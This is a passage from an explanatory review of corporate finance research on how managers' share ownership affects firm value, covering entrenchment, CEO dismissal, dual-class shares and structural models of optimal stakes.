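After the 1980s, votes became a less important defence. Many companies adopted a "poison pill", which lets the other shareholders buy new stock cheaply if somebody builds up a large block without the board's approval. Many states also passed laws that delayed or restricted hostile takeovers. Robert Comment and William Schwert estimated that the proportion of firms on the two main exchanges with at least one such protection rose from under 7% in 1985 to 87% in 1991. A chief executive with 0.1% of the shares can now be nearly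 as safe from a sudden bid as one with 20%. Entrenchment is therefore harder to detect in later data by comparing firms on ownership alone, even if managers as a whole are more secure.

### Dismissal by the board

Boards dismiss executives less often where managers own more, but this alone does not show entrenchment, because those managers may be better at their jobs. A more useful test is how strongly bad results raise the chance of losing the job. Researchers can estimate both with one equation:

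chance of departure = F(a − b × performance − c × stake + d × performance × stake)

F converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If b is positive, good performance makes departure less likely. Performance is measured from its average, so a positive c means that a larger stake makes departure less likely when performance is average. The last term is the test of entrenchment. The effect of performance on the sum is −b + d × stake, so a positive d means that performance matters less as the stake grows. For instance, a poor year might raise the chance of departure from 8% to 20% for managers who own almost nothing, but only from 6% to 8% for those with a large stake.

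Denis, Denis and Sarin (1997), in *Ownership structure and top executive turnover*, found that top executives were less likely to leave firms where officers and directors owned more of the shares, after controlling for share performance. Turnover in those firms also depended significantly less on share performance. Turnover was more likely in firms with a large outside shareholder.

A board might have a harmless reason to react less to bad results. An executive who owns 20% of a company already loses a lot of money when the shares fall, so the board may see less need to threaten dismissal. This could explain the weaker response, but Denis and colleagues also found an unusually high rate of takeover bids and other attempts to gain control in the twelve months before a top executive left, which suggests that outside pressure plays a part. They concluded that ownership affects how boards oversee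 managers partly through its effect on such threats. A manager with enough votes to keep bidders away may therefore also be safer from dismissal by a board that would act only under pressure.

Even a very small stake can protect a manager from dismissal. Dahya, Lonie and Power (1998), in *Ownership Structure, Firm Performance and Top Executive Change*, studied British companies and found that top managers tended to be forced out for poor performance only if they personally owned less than 1% of the shares. Share prices reacted most strongly to a dismissal when the manager owned more than 5%, which is consistent with investors having thought such managers were safe. In the United States, Jagannathan (1996), in *Internal Control Mechanisms and Forced CEO Turnover*, examined 94 forced departures and found that boards removed poorly performing chief executives faster when they owned less. The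 sample leaves out the most entrenched executives because it includes only those who eventually lost their jobs.

One per cent of the votes cannot protect anyone in an election, so here too the stake may be more a sign of founder status or long tenure than the cause of the protection.

### Who counts as dismissed?

Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so researchers use press reports, the timing of the announcement and the executive's age to guess whether a departure was forced. Most methods treat a departure at around retirement age as voluntary. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, show that this misses many departures caused by bad results. Supposedly voluntary departures occur at a rate of 6.8% a year among the best-performing 5% of firms and 13.7% among the worst 5%, a difference that ordinary retirement does not explain.

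Jenter and Lewellen therefore ignore the official reason. They assume that departures at very successful firms have nothing to do with performance, and that any higher rate elsewhere is due to worse results. If p is the departure rate at a given level of performance and q the rate at the most successful firms, the chance that bad performance ends an executive's tenure is

(p − q) / (1 − q)

The denominator allows for executives who would have left that year for both reasons. If 10% leave successful firms each year and 19% leave a group of poor performers, the result is 0.09 / 0.90, or 10%. By this method, bad performance causes between 38% and 55% of all chief executive departures, about twice the share that earlier studies had classified as forced.

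The correction removes much of the evidence that executives become entrenched with time:

| Years in the post | Forced departures per year | Departures due to performance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| 7–8 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 17 or more | 1.0% | 5.3% |

The rate of forced departures falls by more than three-quarters, while the rate of departures due to performance falls by about a quarter. Older executives often hold the most shares, so a similar error could exaggerate how much ownership protects them. The British result and Jagannathan's are open to this doubt because both depend on identifying forced departures. Denis and colleagues' result is less open to it because it concerns how changes of top executive in general respond to share performance.

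Even a real reduction in dismissals need not harm shareholders, since boards can also fire executives too readily. Gao, Harford and Li (2017), in *CEO Turnover–Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms*, compared listed companies with large private ones, using more than 4,000 changes of chief executive between 2001 and 2011. Private companies changed chief executives less often and less in response to performance. But given the same prior performance, results improved more after a change at a private company. Perhaps private owners waited until they were sure the executive was the problem, while some listed companies dismissed executives for bad luck.

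### How much ownership protects a manager

A threshold is hard to find partly because the same stake gives more power at some companies than at others. If a manager has 20% of the votes in a proxy contest and small shareholders cast three-quarters of the other 80%, they cast 60% of the company's votes, and the manager needs a third of these to win. A manager with 5% would need about 46% of the small shareholders' votes, and one with 30% only about 21%. At 43%, the manager wins even if every small shareholder who votes is opposed. If a hostile investor also holds 20%, the manager with 20% needs half of the small shareholders' votes, the same proportion that a manager with no shares would need in an ordinary contest.

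The evidence on outside shareholders is consistent with this arithmetic. Mikkelson and Partch found that a large outside shareholder made a change in control more likely only if that shareholder sat on the board. Holderness complained in 2003 that researchers had hardly begun to ask whether there is a minimum threshold for control, or whether it varies with the firm and its other shareholders.

The levels at which protection appears can still be compared with those at which firm value starts to fall:

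| Whose stake | Protection appears at | Firm value falls from |
|---|---|---|
| The top executive alone | About 1% (forced departures in Britain) | 1%, and again from 20% (Hermalin and Weisbach) |
| Officers and directors together | 20–30% (hostile takeovers, Weston) | 5% (1988 study, directors only); 38% or 49% (McConnell and Servaes) |

For individual executives, the match at 1% is striking, but firm value rises again between 5% and 20% ownership, when the executive should be at least as secure. For insiders as a group, Weston's range fits the 1988 data if Q stayed level until 20%, but it does not fit McConnell and Servaes's estimated curves, where value is still rising at 30% insider ownership. Either the firms in their sample gained so much from better incentives that the loss of outside discipline hardly mattered, or value did drop and the smooth curves do not show it.

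### What control is worth to the person who has it

If managers gained nothing from being secure, entrenchment would cost the other shareholders little. In 1989, Holderness and Michael Barclay used private sales of large blocks of shares to estimate how much they gain. Buyers paid an average of 20% more than the market price, with a median of 16%. A buyer who expected only a proportional share of the firm's profits would not pay this premium. For a 30% block of a company worth $100 million, a 20% premium means paying $36 million for shares that would sell for $30 million on the exchange. The extra $6 million is an estimate of the private benefits of control.

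Premiums tended to be higher for larger blocks, and Saeyoung Chang and David Mayers later found that they were higher for blocks above 25%. This agrees with Weston's range, which came from a different kind of evidence. But about a fifth of the blocks in the 1989 study sold at a discount, mostly in firms that had performed badly, where the work and lawsuits that come with control may outweigh its benefits.

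Holderness points out that a premium does not measure harm. A buyer may pay extra for the pride of running a famous company, which costs the other shareholders nothing. A company may also pay extra because its factories can work together with the target's, which could make everyone richer.

Closed-end funds offer a better measure of the harm than Tobin's Q, because their assets have market prices and no one has to estimate replacement costs. These funds are companies that own a portfolio of securities and whose own shares often trade for less than the portfolio is worth. The managers could usually eliminate this discount by distributing the assets to shareholders, but that would end their jobs. Barclay, Holderness and Jeffrey Pontiff found in 1993 that discounts were significantly larger when managers or people close to them owned a large block of shares. Investors might have bought large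 blocks because the discounts were already wide, but press reports suggested that some of these funds employed the large shareholder's relatives or did business with the shareholder's other companies.

Pay provides less evidence of harm. In 1988 Holderness and Dennis Sheehan compared top executives who owned a majority of their company with executives of similar-sized companies that had no large shareholder. The majority owners received between $23,000 and $34,000 more a year. They had an average of $66 million invested, so the extra pay can hardly have been their reason for buying control. Long tenure may raise a manager's pay more than voting control does. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied oil executives whose pay rose when the world oil price went up, an increase they had not caused. This "pay for luck" increased with time in the job, except where a large shareholder sat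 on the board.

### Votes without shares

Dual-class shares and pyramids separate votes from cash-flow rights, so researchers can study the effect of votes alone. A company might have 90 million shares with one vote each and 10 million with ten votes each. A founder who owns all the ten-vote shares has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 52.6%, but only 10% of the cash flows. The founder wants the company to spend $50 million on a film studio that will earn nothing, and would get $8 million worth of enjoyment from it.

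| How the founder holds control | Founder's cash-flow rights | Founder's part of the loss | Studio built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 52.6% | $26.3 million | No |
| Pyramid, 51% of a firm that owns 51% of this one | 26.0% | $13.0 million | No |
| Pyramid with one more 51% layer | 13.3% | $6.6 million | Yes |
| Dual-class shares | 10.0% | $5.0 million | Yes |

Nobody can remove the founder in any of the four cases, which differ only in how much of the loss the founder bears. If companies like the last two are worth less than companies like the first, weaker discipline cannot be the whole explanation. The damage comes from the founder having control while bearing only a small part of the loss.

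Claessens, Djankov, Fan and Lang made this comparison in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (2002). They traced the ownership of 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies, where pyramids are common, to the person or family in ultimate control. They then calculated the largest shareholder's cash-flow rights and control rights separately. Market value relative to book value was higher where this shareholder had larger cash-flow rights, and lower where control rights exceeded cash-flow rights. The largest shareholder is not always a manager, but in East Asia it is often a family that also runs the firm. The size of the effect may be different in the United States, where law and custom differ.

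Gompers, Ishii and Metrick did the same in *Extreme Governance* (2010), using a comprehensive list they compiled of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders in these firms had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash flows on average. Firm value rose with insiders' cash-flow rights and fell with their voting rights. To deal with endogeneity, they also used instruments that help predict whether a company will adopt two classes of shares, such as whether the company's name included a person's name when it went public. These estimates were similar in size but less statistically significant. A founder who names a company after himself may also run it differently, in which case the instrument would affect value directly.

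Masulis, Wang and Xie tested directly for waste by managers in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009). A dollar in a company's bank account should be worth about a dollar to its shareholders, and less if they expect the managers to squander it. Masulis and colleagues found that cash was worth less to outside shareholders the more the insiders' votes exceeded their cash-flow rights. At companies where this gap was wider, chief executives were also paid more, acquisitions more often reduced shareholder value, and capital spending added less to it. Unmeasured differences in company quality could more easily explain a low Q than these results, because each result concerns a particular use of money. The result on pay also contrasts with Holderness and Sheehan's finding that majority owners took little extra salary. Owners who bear a share of the costs in proportion to their votes may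 have less to gain from overpaying themselves.

### Protecting founders for a while

Google's argument for shielding managers from outside pressure is most plausible when a company is young and the founder knows far more about its prospects than investors do. In the 1988 study, founding families were associated with higher value in young firms and lower value in old ones, which suggests that the benefit may not last.

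Research on dual-class firms has found a similar change with age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were worth more on average when they went public, but the premium disappeared about six to nine years later. Kim and Michaely reported in *Sticking around Too Long?* (2019) that young dual-class firms were at least as efficient as single-class firms, but fell behind in profit margins, innovation and labour productivity as they matured. The decline in efficiency matters because a fall in valuation alone could just mean that investors had been too enthusiastic about famous founders.

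Neither comparison shows what would have happened to the same companies with ordinary shares. Founders with the most promising businesses can demand the most votes, because investors are eager to buy even on unfavourable terms. Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov found evidence of this kind of bargaining in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2022). The gap between founders' votes and their cash-flow rights was largest when founders had a strong bargaining position, and greater availability of private capital helped to explain why founder control had become more common. The early premium may therefore reflect which founders get extra votes more than how they use them. The later decline is harder to explain this way, unless companies with exceptional early prospects tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

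If protection helps at first and harms later, an expiry date would make sense. Some companies have a "sunset" clause that turns the founder's shares into ordinary ones after a set time. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founders in a strong bargaining position were less likely to accept one, so the clause may be missing where the founder has the most power. Control based on ordinary shares has no expiry date, and large blocks tend to last. Barclay and Holderness followed a sample of firms that had a shareholder with at least 5%. Five years later, only 4% of the firms had no such shareholder, and none of these had started with a block of 25% or more.

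Another proposal is tenure voting, in which shares gain votes the longer someone holds them. The Chazen Institute's *The Case for Tenure Voting* recommends it over dual-class shares as a better balance between managers' control and shareholders' rights. The institute estimates that managers who keep at least 20–30% of the shares for the long term will retain control even in a proxy battle. For example, if a manager's 25% carries four votes per share and all other shares carry one, the manager has 100 of every 175 votes, or 57%. Long-term outside investors would also gain extra votes, which dual-class shares do not allow. But a founder who never sells would keep control indefinitely with a much smaller stake than ordinary shares would require.

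### Votes, shares or both

The dual-class and East Asian results suggest that harm follows votes, while cash-flow rights reduce it. In its simplest form, with c for the insiders' cash-flow rights and v for their votes, the relation is

Q = k + βc − γv

where β and γ are both positive. For ordinary shares c and v are the same, so the slope of Q on insider ownership is β − γ. Suppose that each percentage point of cash-flow rights raises Q by 0.020 and each point of votes lowers it by 0.015. A larger ordinary stake then raises Q by 0.005 per point. If the effect of votes is 0.025 instead, the same stake lowers Q by 0.005. Both forces are strong in either case, but a study of ordinary shares sees only the small difference between them, and a modest change in the sample can reverse its sign. This may be one reason why the early value studies disagreed about what happens between 10% and 20%.

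A straight-line formula, however, cannot describe firm value that rises and then falls. That pattern requires additional votes to do more harm over some ranges than others. The takeover evidence gives a reason to expect this, since a manager who goes from 20% to 30% of the votes may become safe from a hostile bidder, while one who goes from 60% to 70% was already safe. The dual-class studies help less in locating the range where added votes do the most harm, because most of their insiders already have enough votes to be safe.

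## A model without entrenchment, and tests from outside shocks, 2003 to 2017

The dual-class studies suggest that votes can lower a firm's value, but they do not show that votes produce the hump found among firms with ordinary shares. *Structural Models and Endogeneity in Corporate Finance* (Coles, Lemmon and Meschke, 2012; first circulated in 2003) reproduced the hump with a model in which shareholders set the manager's stake and nobody is entrenched.

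They started from a puzzle in their data on American chief executives. The usual quadratic put the peak of Q at a stake of 20.0%. If that relationship were causal, raising a chief executive's stake from 14.3% to 20.0% would add $662 million to the average firm's value. They doubted that arranging a larger stake could cost enough to make firms forgo that gain. The $662 million is too high for the firms where chief executives hold such large stakes, because it is based on average assets of $9.6 billion. In the tenth of firms with the largest stakes, median assets were $540 million, and the same rise in Q would be worth about $38 million. That is still a large gain to forgo, and entrenchment can't explain why firms would do so, since a chief executive below the peak would share in the gain.

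### Choosing a size and a stake

In the model, a firm's cash flow is

p·Iʸ·gᶻ + Iˣ·ε

where I is the firm's assets, g the manager's effort and ε chance. The exponent y is the productivity of capital, which determines how slowly the returns diminish as the firm adds assets. The exponent z is the productivity of the manager's effort. The number p scales cash flow to the profit margin, and x sets how fast risk grows with size.

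Shareholders choose the assets and a pay contract, which consists of a fixed salary plus a fraction m of the cash flow. They cannot see how hard the manager works. If effort is measured by what it costs the manager in money, a manager who dislikes risk chooses g to maximise

salary + m·p·Iʸ·gᶻ − g − ½·r·m²·σ²·I²ˣ

Here r is the manager's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of ε. The last term is the cost of having one's pay depend on luck, and it quadruples when the stake doubles. The manager works harder until another dollar's worth of effort brings in only one more dollar of pay:

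g = (m·z·p·Iʸ)^(1/(1−z))

A larger stake therefore produces more effort. But shareholders have to pay the manager enough to take the job, so they end up bearing the cost of both the effort and the risk. They choose I and m to maximise what is left:

p·Iʸ·gᶻ − g − ½·r·m²·σ²·I²ˣ − I

As in Demsetz's argument, a small managerial stake can be best for a firm, either because the manager's effort matters little or because the firm's risks are too large to put on one person.

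### Working backwards from real firms

Coles and colleagues used 8,570 yearly observations from 1993 to 2000. They counted the chief executive's options as well as shares, much as Palia had. The average stake was 3.3% and the median 1.3%.

For each observation they knew the stake and the firm's assets, and needed to find y and z. They set r at 1, took σ from the volatility of share prices, and estimated x at about 0.5 from how risk rises with size. They then solved for the y and z that would make the observed stake and assets the best choices. From these they calculated each firm's predicted Q and added random noise. They used actual Q only to set p for each industry, so that the model's average matched the real one. Using a single p for all industries gave similar results. They did not fit the model to each firm's own Q, so the simulated values would not necessarily behave like the real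 ones.

The recovered productivities look sensible across industries. Managers matter most relative to capital in recreation (which includes films) and in business and personal services, and least in utilities and tobacco.

The simulated data also produced the hump. With real Q, the coefficients were 8.59 on the stake and −21.42 on its square, which puts the peak at 20.0%. With simulated Q, they were 8.56 and −20.21, with a peak at 21.2%. The two curves almost coincide, but simulated Q matches real Q much less closely for individual firms, with a correlation of only 0.34.

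### Why the best contracts trace a hump

The recovered values of z are tiny, with a median of 0.00001. Taken literally, doubling the chief executive's effort at the median firm would raise cash flow by less than a thousandth of one per cent. When z is this small and x is 0.5, the model's solution is very nearly

Q = 1/y

m = √(z / (y·r·σ²))

At the median values of y and z, these formulas give a Q of 1.73 and a stake of 1.2%, the same as the full solution after rounding.

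In the first formula, Q is lower when capital is more productive, which may seem backwards. Shareholders add assets until the last dollar spent adds only a dollar of value, but Q is an average over all the dollars, including the earlier, more profitable ones. If y is 0.8, returns diminish slowly, so the firm grows very large and Q is 1.25. If y is 0.5, the firm stops growing much sooner and Q is 2.

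The second formula says that the best stake rises with the importance of the manager relative to capital. Coles and colleagues sorted the observations into tenths by the chief executive's stake. These are the medians for five of the ten groups:

| Group | Stake | Assets | y | z | Simulated Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.13% | $11.8 billion | 0.68 | 0.0000001 | 1.47 |
| Fifth | 1.1% | $1.3 billion | 0.59 | 0.000008 | 1.69 |
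| Seventh | 2.2% | $678 million | 0.52 | 0.00003 | 1.92 |
| Ninth | 5.5% | $423 million | 0.50 | 0.00016 | 2.03 |
| Highest | 13.7% | $540 million | 0.51 | 0.0012 | 1.95 |

From the lowest group to the ninth, z rises and y falls, so stakes and Q rise together. In the highest group, z is much larger than in the ninth, which raises the stake, but y is also slightly larger, which lowers Q. A quadratic fitted through all these firms therefore rises and then falls, even though every firm is at its own optimum.

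The curve badly mispredicts what would happen if any one of these firms changed its chief executive's stake. For a firm with the ninth group's median values, the fitted curve predicts that raising the stake from 5.5% to 20% would increase Q by about 0.50. Under the model's equations, the extra effort is worth less than $0.2 million and the extra risk costs almost $0.9 million, so the firm loses about $0.7 million and Q falls by less than 0.002.

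The table also shows that much of the result comes from firm size. Coles and colleagues infer y almost entirely from a firm's assets, so simulated Q is high where firms are small. Median assets fall as stakes rise, then increase a little in the highest group, and the simulated hump largely reflects this pattern. The final fall in Q is also slight, and the highest group's median stake is well below 21.2%, so few firms lie on the downward side of the curve.

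The model can produce other shapes. If risk grows in proportion to assets (x = 1), the curve slopes upwards throughout. Coles and colleagues suggest that such differences between samples could explain why earlier studies disagreed.

### Testing the usual remedies

Researchers working with real data never know the right answer, so they can't tell whether a remedy for endogeneity has worked. In the simulated data, Coles and colleagues knew that differences in y and z had produced the whole relation between stakes and Q. They applied the standard remedies to see which would make the hump disappear:

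| Remedy | Coefficient on stake | Coefficient on its square | Significant hump left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.56 | −20.21 | Yes |
| Control for sales | 2.72 | −6.05 | Yes |
| Control for assets | 0.59 | −1.40 | No |
| Firm fixed effects | 3.43 | −5.28 | Yes |
| Fixed effects plus sales, debt, research and advertising | 1.79 | −2.96 | Yes |
| Instruments built from z | 3.28 | −8.10 | Yes |
| The true y and z, with their squares and inverses | 0.01 | 0.08 | No |

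Controlling for sales, a common measure of size, removed about two-thirds of the hump. Controlling for assets removed nearly all of it, which is unsurprising when assets determine y. More interestingly, controlling for assets also removed the hump in real Q, where the coefficients shrank to 1.61 and −5.00 and lost significance. But this may be because book assets are the denominator of Q, so controlling for them captures more than size.

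Fixed effects failed in the simulated data because the productivity terms y and z change over time within each firm. They must change, because the simulation method attributes every change in a chief executive's stake or a firm's assets to a change in productivity. With real Q, fixed effects did remove the significant hump, although the estimates were much less precise. The simulation therefore shows that fixed effects can fail, but not that they did so in Himmelberg and colleagues' study.

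The instruments are the most worrying case. They shrank the false hump to less than half its original size but did not remove it, because z is correlated with y and the part of the stake that z predicts still carries some information about y. The instruments nonetheless look excellent by the usual statistical standards, since functions of z explain about 79% of the variation in stakes and less than 1% of the variation in simulated Q. Real instruments, such as a chief executive's age, could have the same flaw, and researchers would not have the true y to check them against.

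When Coles and colleagues controlled for y and z only linearly, the ownership coefficients stayed significant, but their signs reversed. The hump disappeared only when they also added the squares and inverses of y and z, because Q depends on 1/y.

### The assumption of optimal choices

Coles and colleagues assume that the managerial stake and firm size they observe are best for the firm. Because they have two unknowns, y and z, and two observed numbers, they can always find values that fit. Suppose a founder owns 30% of a company, should have retired years ago, and has enough votes to stay. The model leaves out voting, so it treats the founder as a manager whose effort is unusually productive. The firm's Q could be low because of entrenchment, and the procedure could not detect it.

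The hump is therefore weak evidence for entrenchment, because a model without entrenchment can produce much the same curve, though the close match doesn't rule entrenchment out. Other optimal contracts can also link ownership to value. Acharya and Bisin (2009), in *Managerial hedging, equity ownership, and firm value*, derive such a link by assuming that managers can insure themselves against market-wide risks but not against risks specific to their firm, and so pass up some firm-specific projects.

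The tiny values of z are another reason for caution. They imply that the chief executive's effort hardly affects firm value, so neither alignment nor entrenchment can matter much in the model. The model shows well how size and ownership can make a regression misleading, but it gives a poor estimate of how much managers contribute to firm value.

Comparing firms at their usual levels of ownership was unlikely to settle the matter. Later researchers looked at what happened when ownership changed.

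### When insiders buy shares

Officers and directors of American companies had to report their trades by the tenth of the following month. McConnell, Servaes and Lins (2008), in *Changes in insider ownership and changes in the market value*, studied 4,141 open-market purchases of at least 10,000 shares by these insiders, at 1,700 companies between 1994 and 1999. For each purchase, they added up the company's daily returns above the market's over six days, starting on the reporting date. Little else about a firm changes in six days, so lasting differences between firms drop out, as they do with fixed effects. Every observation includes a real change in ownership, which answers Zhou's complaint that ownership hardly changes from year to year.

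If Q follows the quadratic b₀ + b₁m + b₂m², a purchase that raises the insiders' stake from m to m + d changes Q by

b₁d + b₂d² + 2b₂dm

The last term means that the same purchase should help less, and eventually do harm, the more insiders already own. McConnell and colleagues first estimated the three coefficients separately, at 0.58, −1.58 and −1.10. The first was significant and the other two narrowly missed the usual threshold. Under the formula, the third should be twice the second. It isn't, but the estimates are imprecise enough for chance to explain the gap. When they constrained the coefficients to fit the formula, they got 0.38, −0.49 and −0.98. A small purchase then stops helping when insiders own 0.38/0.98, or 39%, very close to the peak of 38% in McConnell and Servaes's data for 1986.

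In a simpler test, McConnell and colleagues split the sample at the median insider stake of 13.8%. Below it, a purchase of 1% of the company raised the share price by about 0.7%. Above it, the effect was 0.83 percentage points lower, or about −0.1%. The difference between the two groups is significant, but −0.1% is close to zero, so the study supports a rise and a later flattening better than it supports a fall. In a companion paper, the same researchers found that financial analysts raised their profit forecasts after purchases at firms with low insider ownership and lowered them at firms with high insider ownership, which is better evidence for a fall.

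Even the rise in value is only about a tenth of the one Morck and colleagues reported in 1988. Their first slope implies that an extra percentage point of board ownership is associated with about 7% higher value at the average firm, compared with 0.7% here.

This design assumes that investors react to the change in ownership itself. But an executive who buys shares may know that the company is about to do well, and the price may rise because the purchase signals this. For a purchase of average size at a firm with average insider ownership, the three main coefficients predict a gain of only about 0.15%, while the average gain was 0.94%. Most of the rise must have another source, and good news is the obvious candidate. McConnell and colleagues tested the signalling explanation and rejected it. Signalling could produce their pattern only if the signal were weaker at firms with high insider ownership.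 That is possible, for instance if large owners often buy to strengthen their control and small ones buy because the shares are cheap.

They also tested a milder version of Demsetz's argument, in which firms drift away from their best ownership level and insiders buy shares to return to it. They used Himmelberg and colleagues' regression to predict each firm's best level, and found that firms whose insiders bought were on average already at about that level. Share prices also did not rise more at firms that seemed to have too little insider ownership. But the regression predicts the ownership level of similar firms, which is the best level only if those firms have chosen well.

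### Large increases and large decreases

The median purchase in that study was 0.15% of the company, too little to change anyone's power. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2008), in *Managerial Ownership Dynamics and Firm Value*, looked at years in which the combined stake of officers and directors changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. They had about 28,000 yearly observations of 4,900 American firms from 1988 to 2003, and left out dual-class companies. A third of the observations included a change this large, with 5,959 decreases and 3,454 increases. Insiders' ownership fell by an average of one percentage point a year.

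They related the change in ownership in one year to the change in Q in the next, to avoid picking up the effect of value on ownership. Investors learn some of what insiders did only from the proxy statement, a document sent to shareholders after the year ends. If the market is efficient, nobody could have predicted next year's rise in Q, so it cannot have caused insiders to buy this year. They also used firm fixed effects and controlled for past share returns.

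Q rose after large increases in ownership but did not fall after large decreases. The rise came from shares that officers acquired, while directors' acquisitions made no apparent difference. This fits the idea that a stake matters most to the people who run the company. It contrasts with the 1986 draft by Morck and colleagues, in which outside directors accounted for most of the result.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue that a fall in managerial ownership need not harm a firm, because managers choose when to sell. They tend to sell after the shares have done well, when the firm is maturing and outside investors no longer need managers to hold a large stake as reassurance. A manager whose sale would damage the company has a reason to wait, since the damage would also reduce the value of their remaining shares. In more than a quarter of the large decreases, insiders sold too little to matter, and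 their percentage fell because the company had issued new shares. An executive who keeps a million shares while the company doubles its share count owns half the percentage they did before but has the same amount of money at risk.

The increases are also hard to interpret, because they were more common at firms that had recently performed badly or run short of finance. Part of the later rise in Q could therefore be a recovery that would have happened anyway. Controlling for past returns helps, but it doesn't account for officers' private information. An officer who expects a recovery has a good reason to buy, and can probably see it coming more clearly than an outside director can. Fahlenbrach and Stulz doubt that managers time their purchases, because poor returns did little to predict them, but a manager with private information could buy without waiting for the price to fall.

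The timing also depends on investors learning about trades late. But investors knew about many open-market purchases within weeks, a fact that McConnell and colleagues relied on. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite an estimate that at least 24% of yearly observations include trades reported with a long delay, so some of the news arrived in the following year, but much of it did not.

The comparison of increases and decreases mainly tests the rising part of the curve, and only partly supports it. It does not identify the level at which ownership begins to do harm. But insiders at firms with large ownership changes already owned more than insiders at other firms, and further increases at these firms were associated with a higher Q on average. This is hard to reconcile with the steady decline in Q that Morck and colleagues reported as ownership rises from 5% to 25%.

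### A tax cut that left votes unchanged

Insiders in both of these studies chose when to buy or sell, so a change from outside the firm is a better test. In 2003 the United States cut the top federal tax rate on dividends from 38.6% to 15%, and the rate on long-term capital gains from 20% to 15%. Ma, in *Payout Taxation and Corporate Investment*, explains how this raised managers' after-tax stakes without anyone trading a share. A manager who owned 10% of a company kept 6.14% of its dividends after tax before the cut and 8.5% afterwards, while the manager's votes stayed at 10%.

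The company jet described earlier shows who should respond. It costs the firm $10 million and is worth $2 million to the manager, who at first sight should give it up at a stake of 20%. But if the manager would have received the money as taxed dividends, and pays no tax on the use of the jet, the condition for ordering it is

$2 million > stake × (1 − tax rate) × $10 million

At a tax rate of 38.6%, managers order the jet if they own less than about 33% of the firm. At 15%, the limit falls to about 24%, so the tax cut leads only managers who own between 24% and 33% to give up the jet. The limits differ for other perks, but a manager who owns nothing never responds to the cut, and one who owns nearly everything had little waste left to eliminate. The gain should therefore be largest at intermediate levels of ownership.

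Li, Sun and Yannelis found such a pattern in firm performance. Sun (2015) describes the design as difference-in-differences, which compares the change in performance after 2003 across firms whose managers had owned different amounts beforehand. The improvement was significant, and it rose and then fell as the managers' stake increased. It was larger at firms with worse agency problems or weaker alternative checks on managers.

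This curve is hump-shaped like those in the earlier studies, but it plots the gain in value from a slightly larger after-tax stake, while they plotted the level of value against ownership. The gain shrinks towards zero at high ownership, which means that value is still rising, but more slowly, as in Jensen and Meckling's model. The evidence from the tax cut supports the rising part of the original curve. It cannot test the entrenchment effect, because the tax cut gave managers no additional votes.

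The design assumes that firms with small, medium and large managerial stakes would have followed similar paths without the tax cut, but it does not require ownership to be random. The assumption could fail if, for example, the medium group contained more young firms that were recovering quickly from the 2001 recession. The tax cut also changed how much outside shareholders kept and what it cost firms to raise money, which matters if those effects differed between the groups.

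Ma applied the same design to research and patents, and found that a larger after-tax stake can also do harm. After the cut, firms with medium managerial ownership raised research spending by about 0.5% of their assets and produced about 7% more patents. Firms with high managerial ownership cut research spending by nearly 0.4% of assets and produced 8% fewer patents, and their new patents were more incremental. Ma attributes this to risk. Taxes had absorbed part of the managers' gains and losses, and after 2003 they absorbed less. As in the model of Coles and colleagues, the burden of risk rises with the square of the stake, so managers with large stakes felt the change most. The results also fit *The Economics of Managerial Taxes and Corporate Risk-Taking*, which found more risk-taking at firms whose managers faced higher personal tax rates.

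This is the strongest evidence so far that something other than entrenchment can make high ownership harmful. Fama and Jensen had suggested that managers with most of their wealth in one company would avoid risky projects, and the managers here seem to have done so without becoming harder to remove. But fewer patents don't necessarily mean a lower firm value, since some research isn't worth its cost. The result therefore supports one possible cause of a fall in value but doesn't measure the fall.

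### Where outside discipline is weak

If large stakes harm a firm by protecting its manager, the harm should appear mainly where nothing else disciplines the manager. Kim and Lu (2011), *CEO ownership, external governance, and risk-taking*, found that firm value rose and then fell as the chief executive's stake grew, but only among firms with weak outside discipline. An earlier draft, Kim and Lu (2009), *CEO Share Ownership and Firm Valuation*, gives detailed estimates for 2,482 American firms from 1992 to 2006, with 19,729 yearly observations and an average chief executive's stake of 2.8%.

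Kim and Lu first repeated Himmelberg and colleagues' fixed effects regression with the combined stake of up to five top executives, and also found no significant relation. But the number of executives in their database varied from year to year for all but 99 of the firms. If a firm's entry lists five executives one year and four the next, its recorded ownership falls even if nobody has sold a share, and fixed effects magnify this kind of error. When they kept only the years with all five executives, they found a significant hump-shaped relation that peaked at 26% ownership. For the chief executive alone, the peak was at 29%. This shows how easily poor ownership data can hide a relation, but it does not overturn Himmelberg and colleagues' null result, which used figures from company filings.

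Kim and Lu then split the firms by competition, since a badly run firm with many rivals is more likely to fail. They also split them by how concentrated institutional investors' shares were, since a few large institutions have more reason to monitor a manager than many small ones. In both cases the hump was significant in the half with weaker discipline and absent in the other half. Among firms with less competition, it peaked at 26% ownership. The results were similar when they gave each chief executive a separate baseline at each firm, and when they used the previous year's ownership.

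This design tests both parts of the curve. Kim and Lu interpret the rising part as a small stake disciplining the manager where competitors or institutions do not, and the falling part as a large stake protecting the manager where nobody else can apply pressure. They argue that where discipline is strong, shareholders can set the stake at its best level, and Demsetz's prediction of no relation between ownership and firm value holds.

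Splitting the sample this way assumes that firms with weak discipline do not differ from the others in some way that would create a hump on its own. This assumption could fail because firms with few competitors have more market power, which raises Q, and because institutions choose which companies to invest in. The difference between a significant estimate in one half and an insignificant one in the other can also be due to chance.

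To address the remaining endogeneity, Kim and Lu used the same instruments as Himmelberg and colleagues, firm size and share volatility. The hump then disappeared, even in the half of firms with weak discipline. They blamed the method's low precision and looked at narrower groups, finding a significant hump in the tenth of firms with the weakest discipline by each measure. This is weak support, because testing several groups makes a significant result by chance more likely, and Coles and colleagues had shown that a false hump can appear even with much better instruments.

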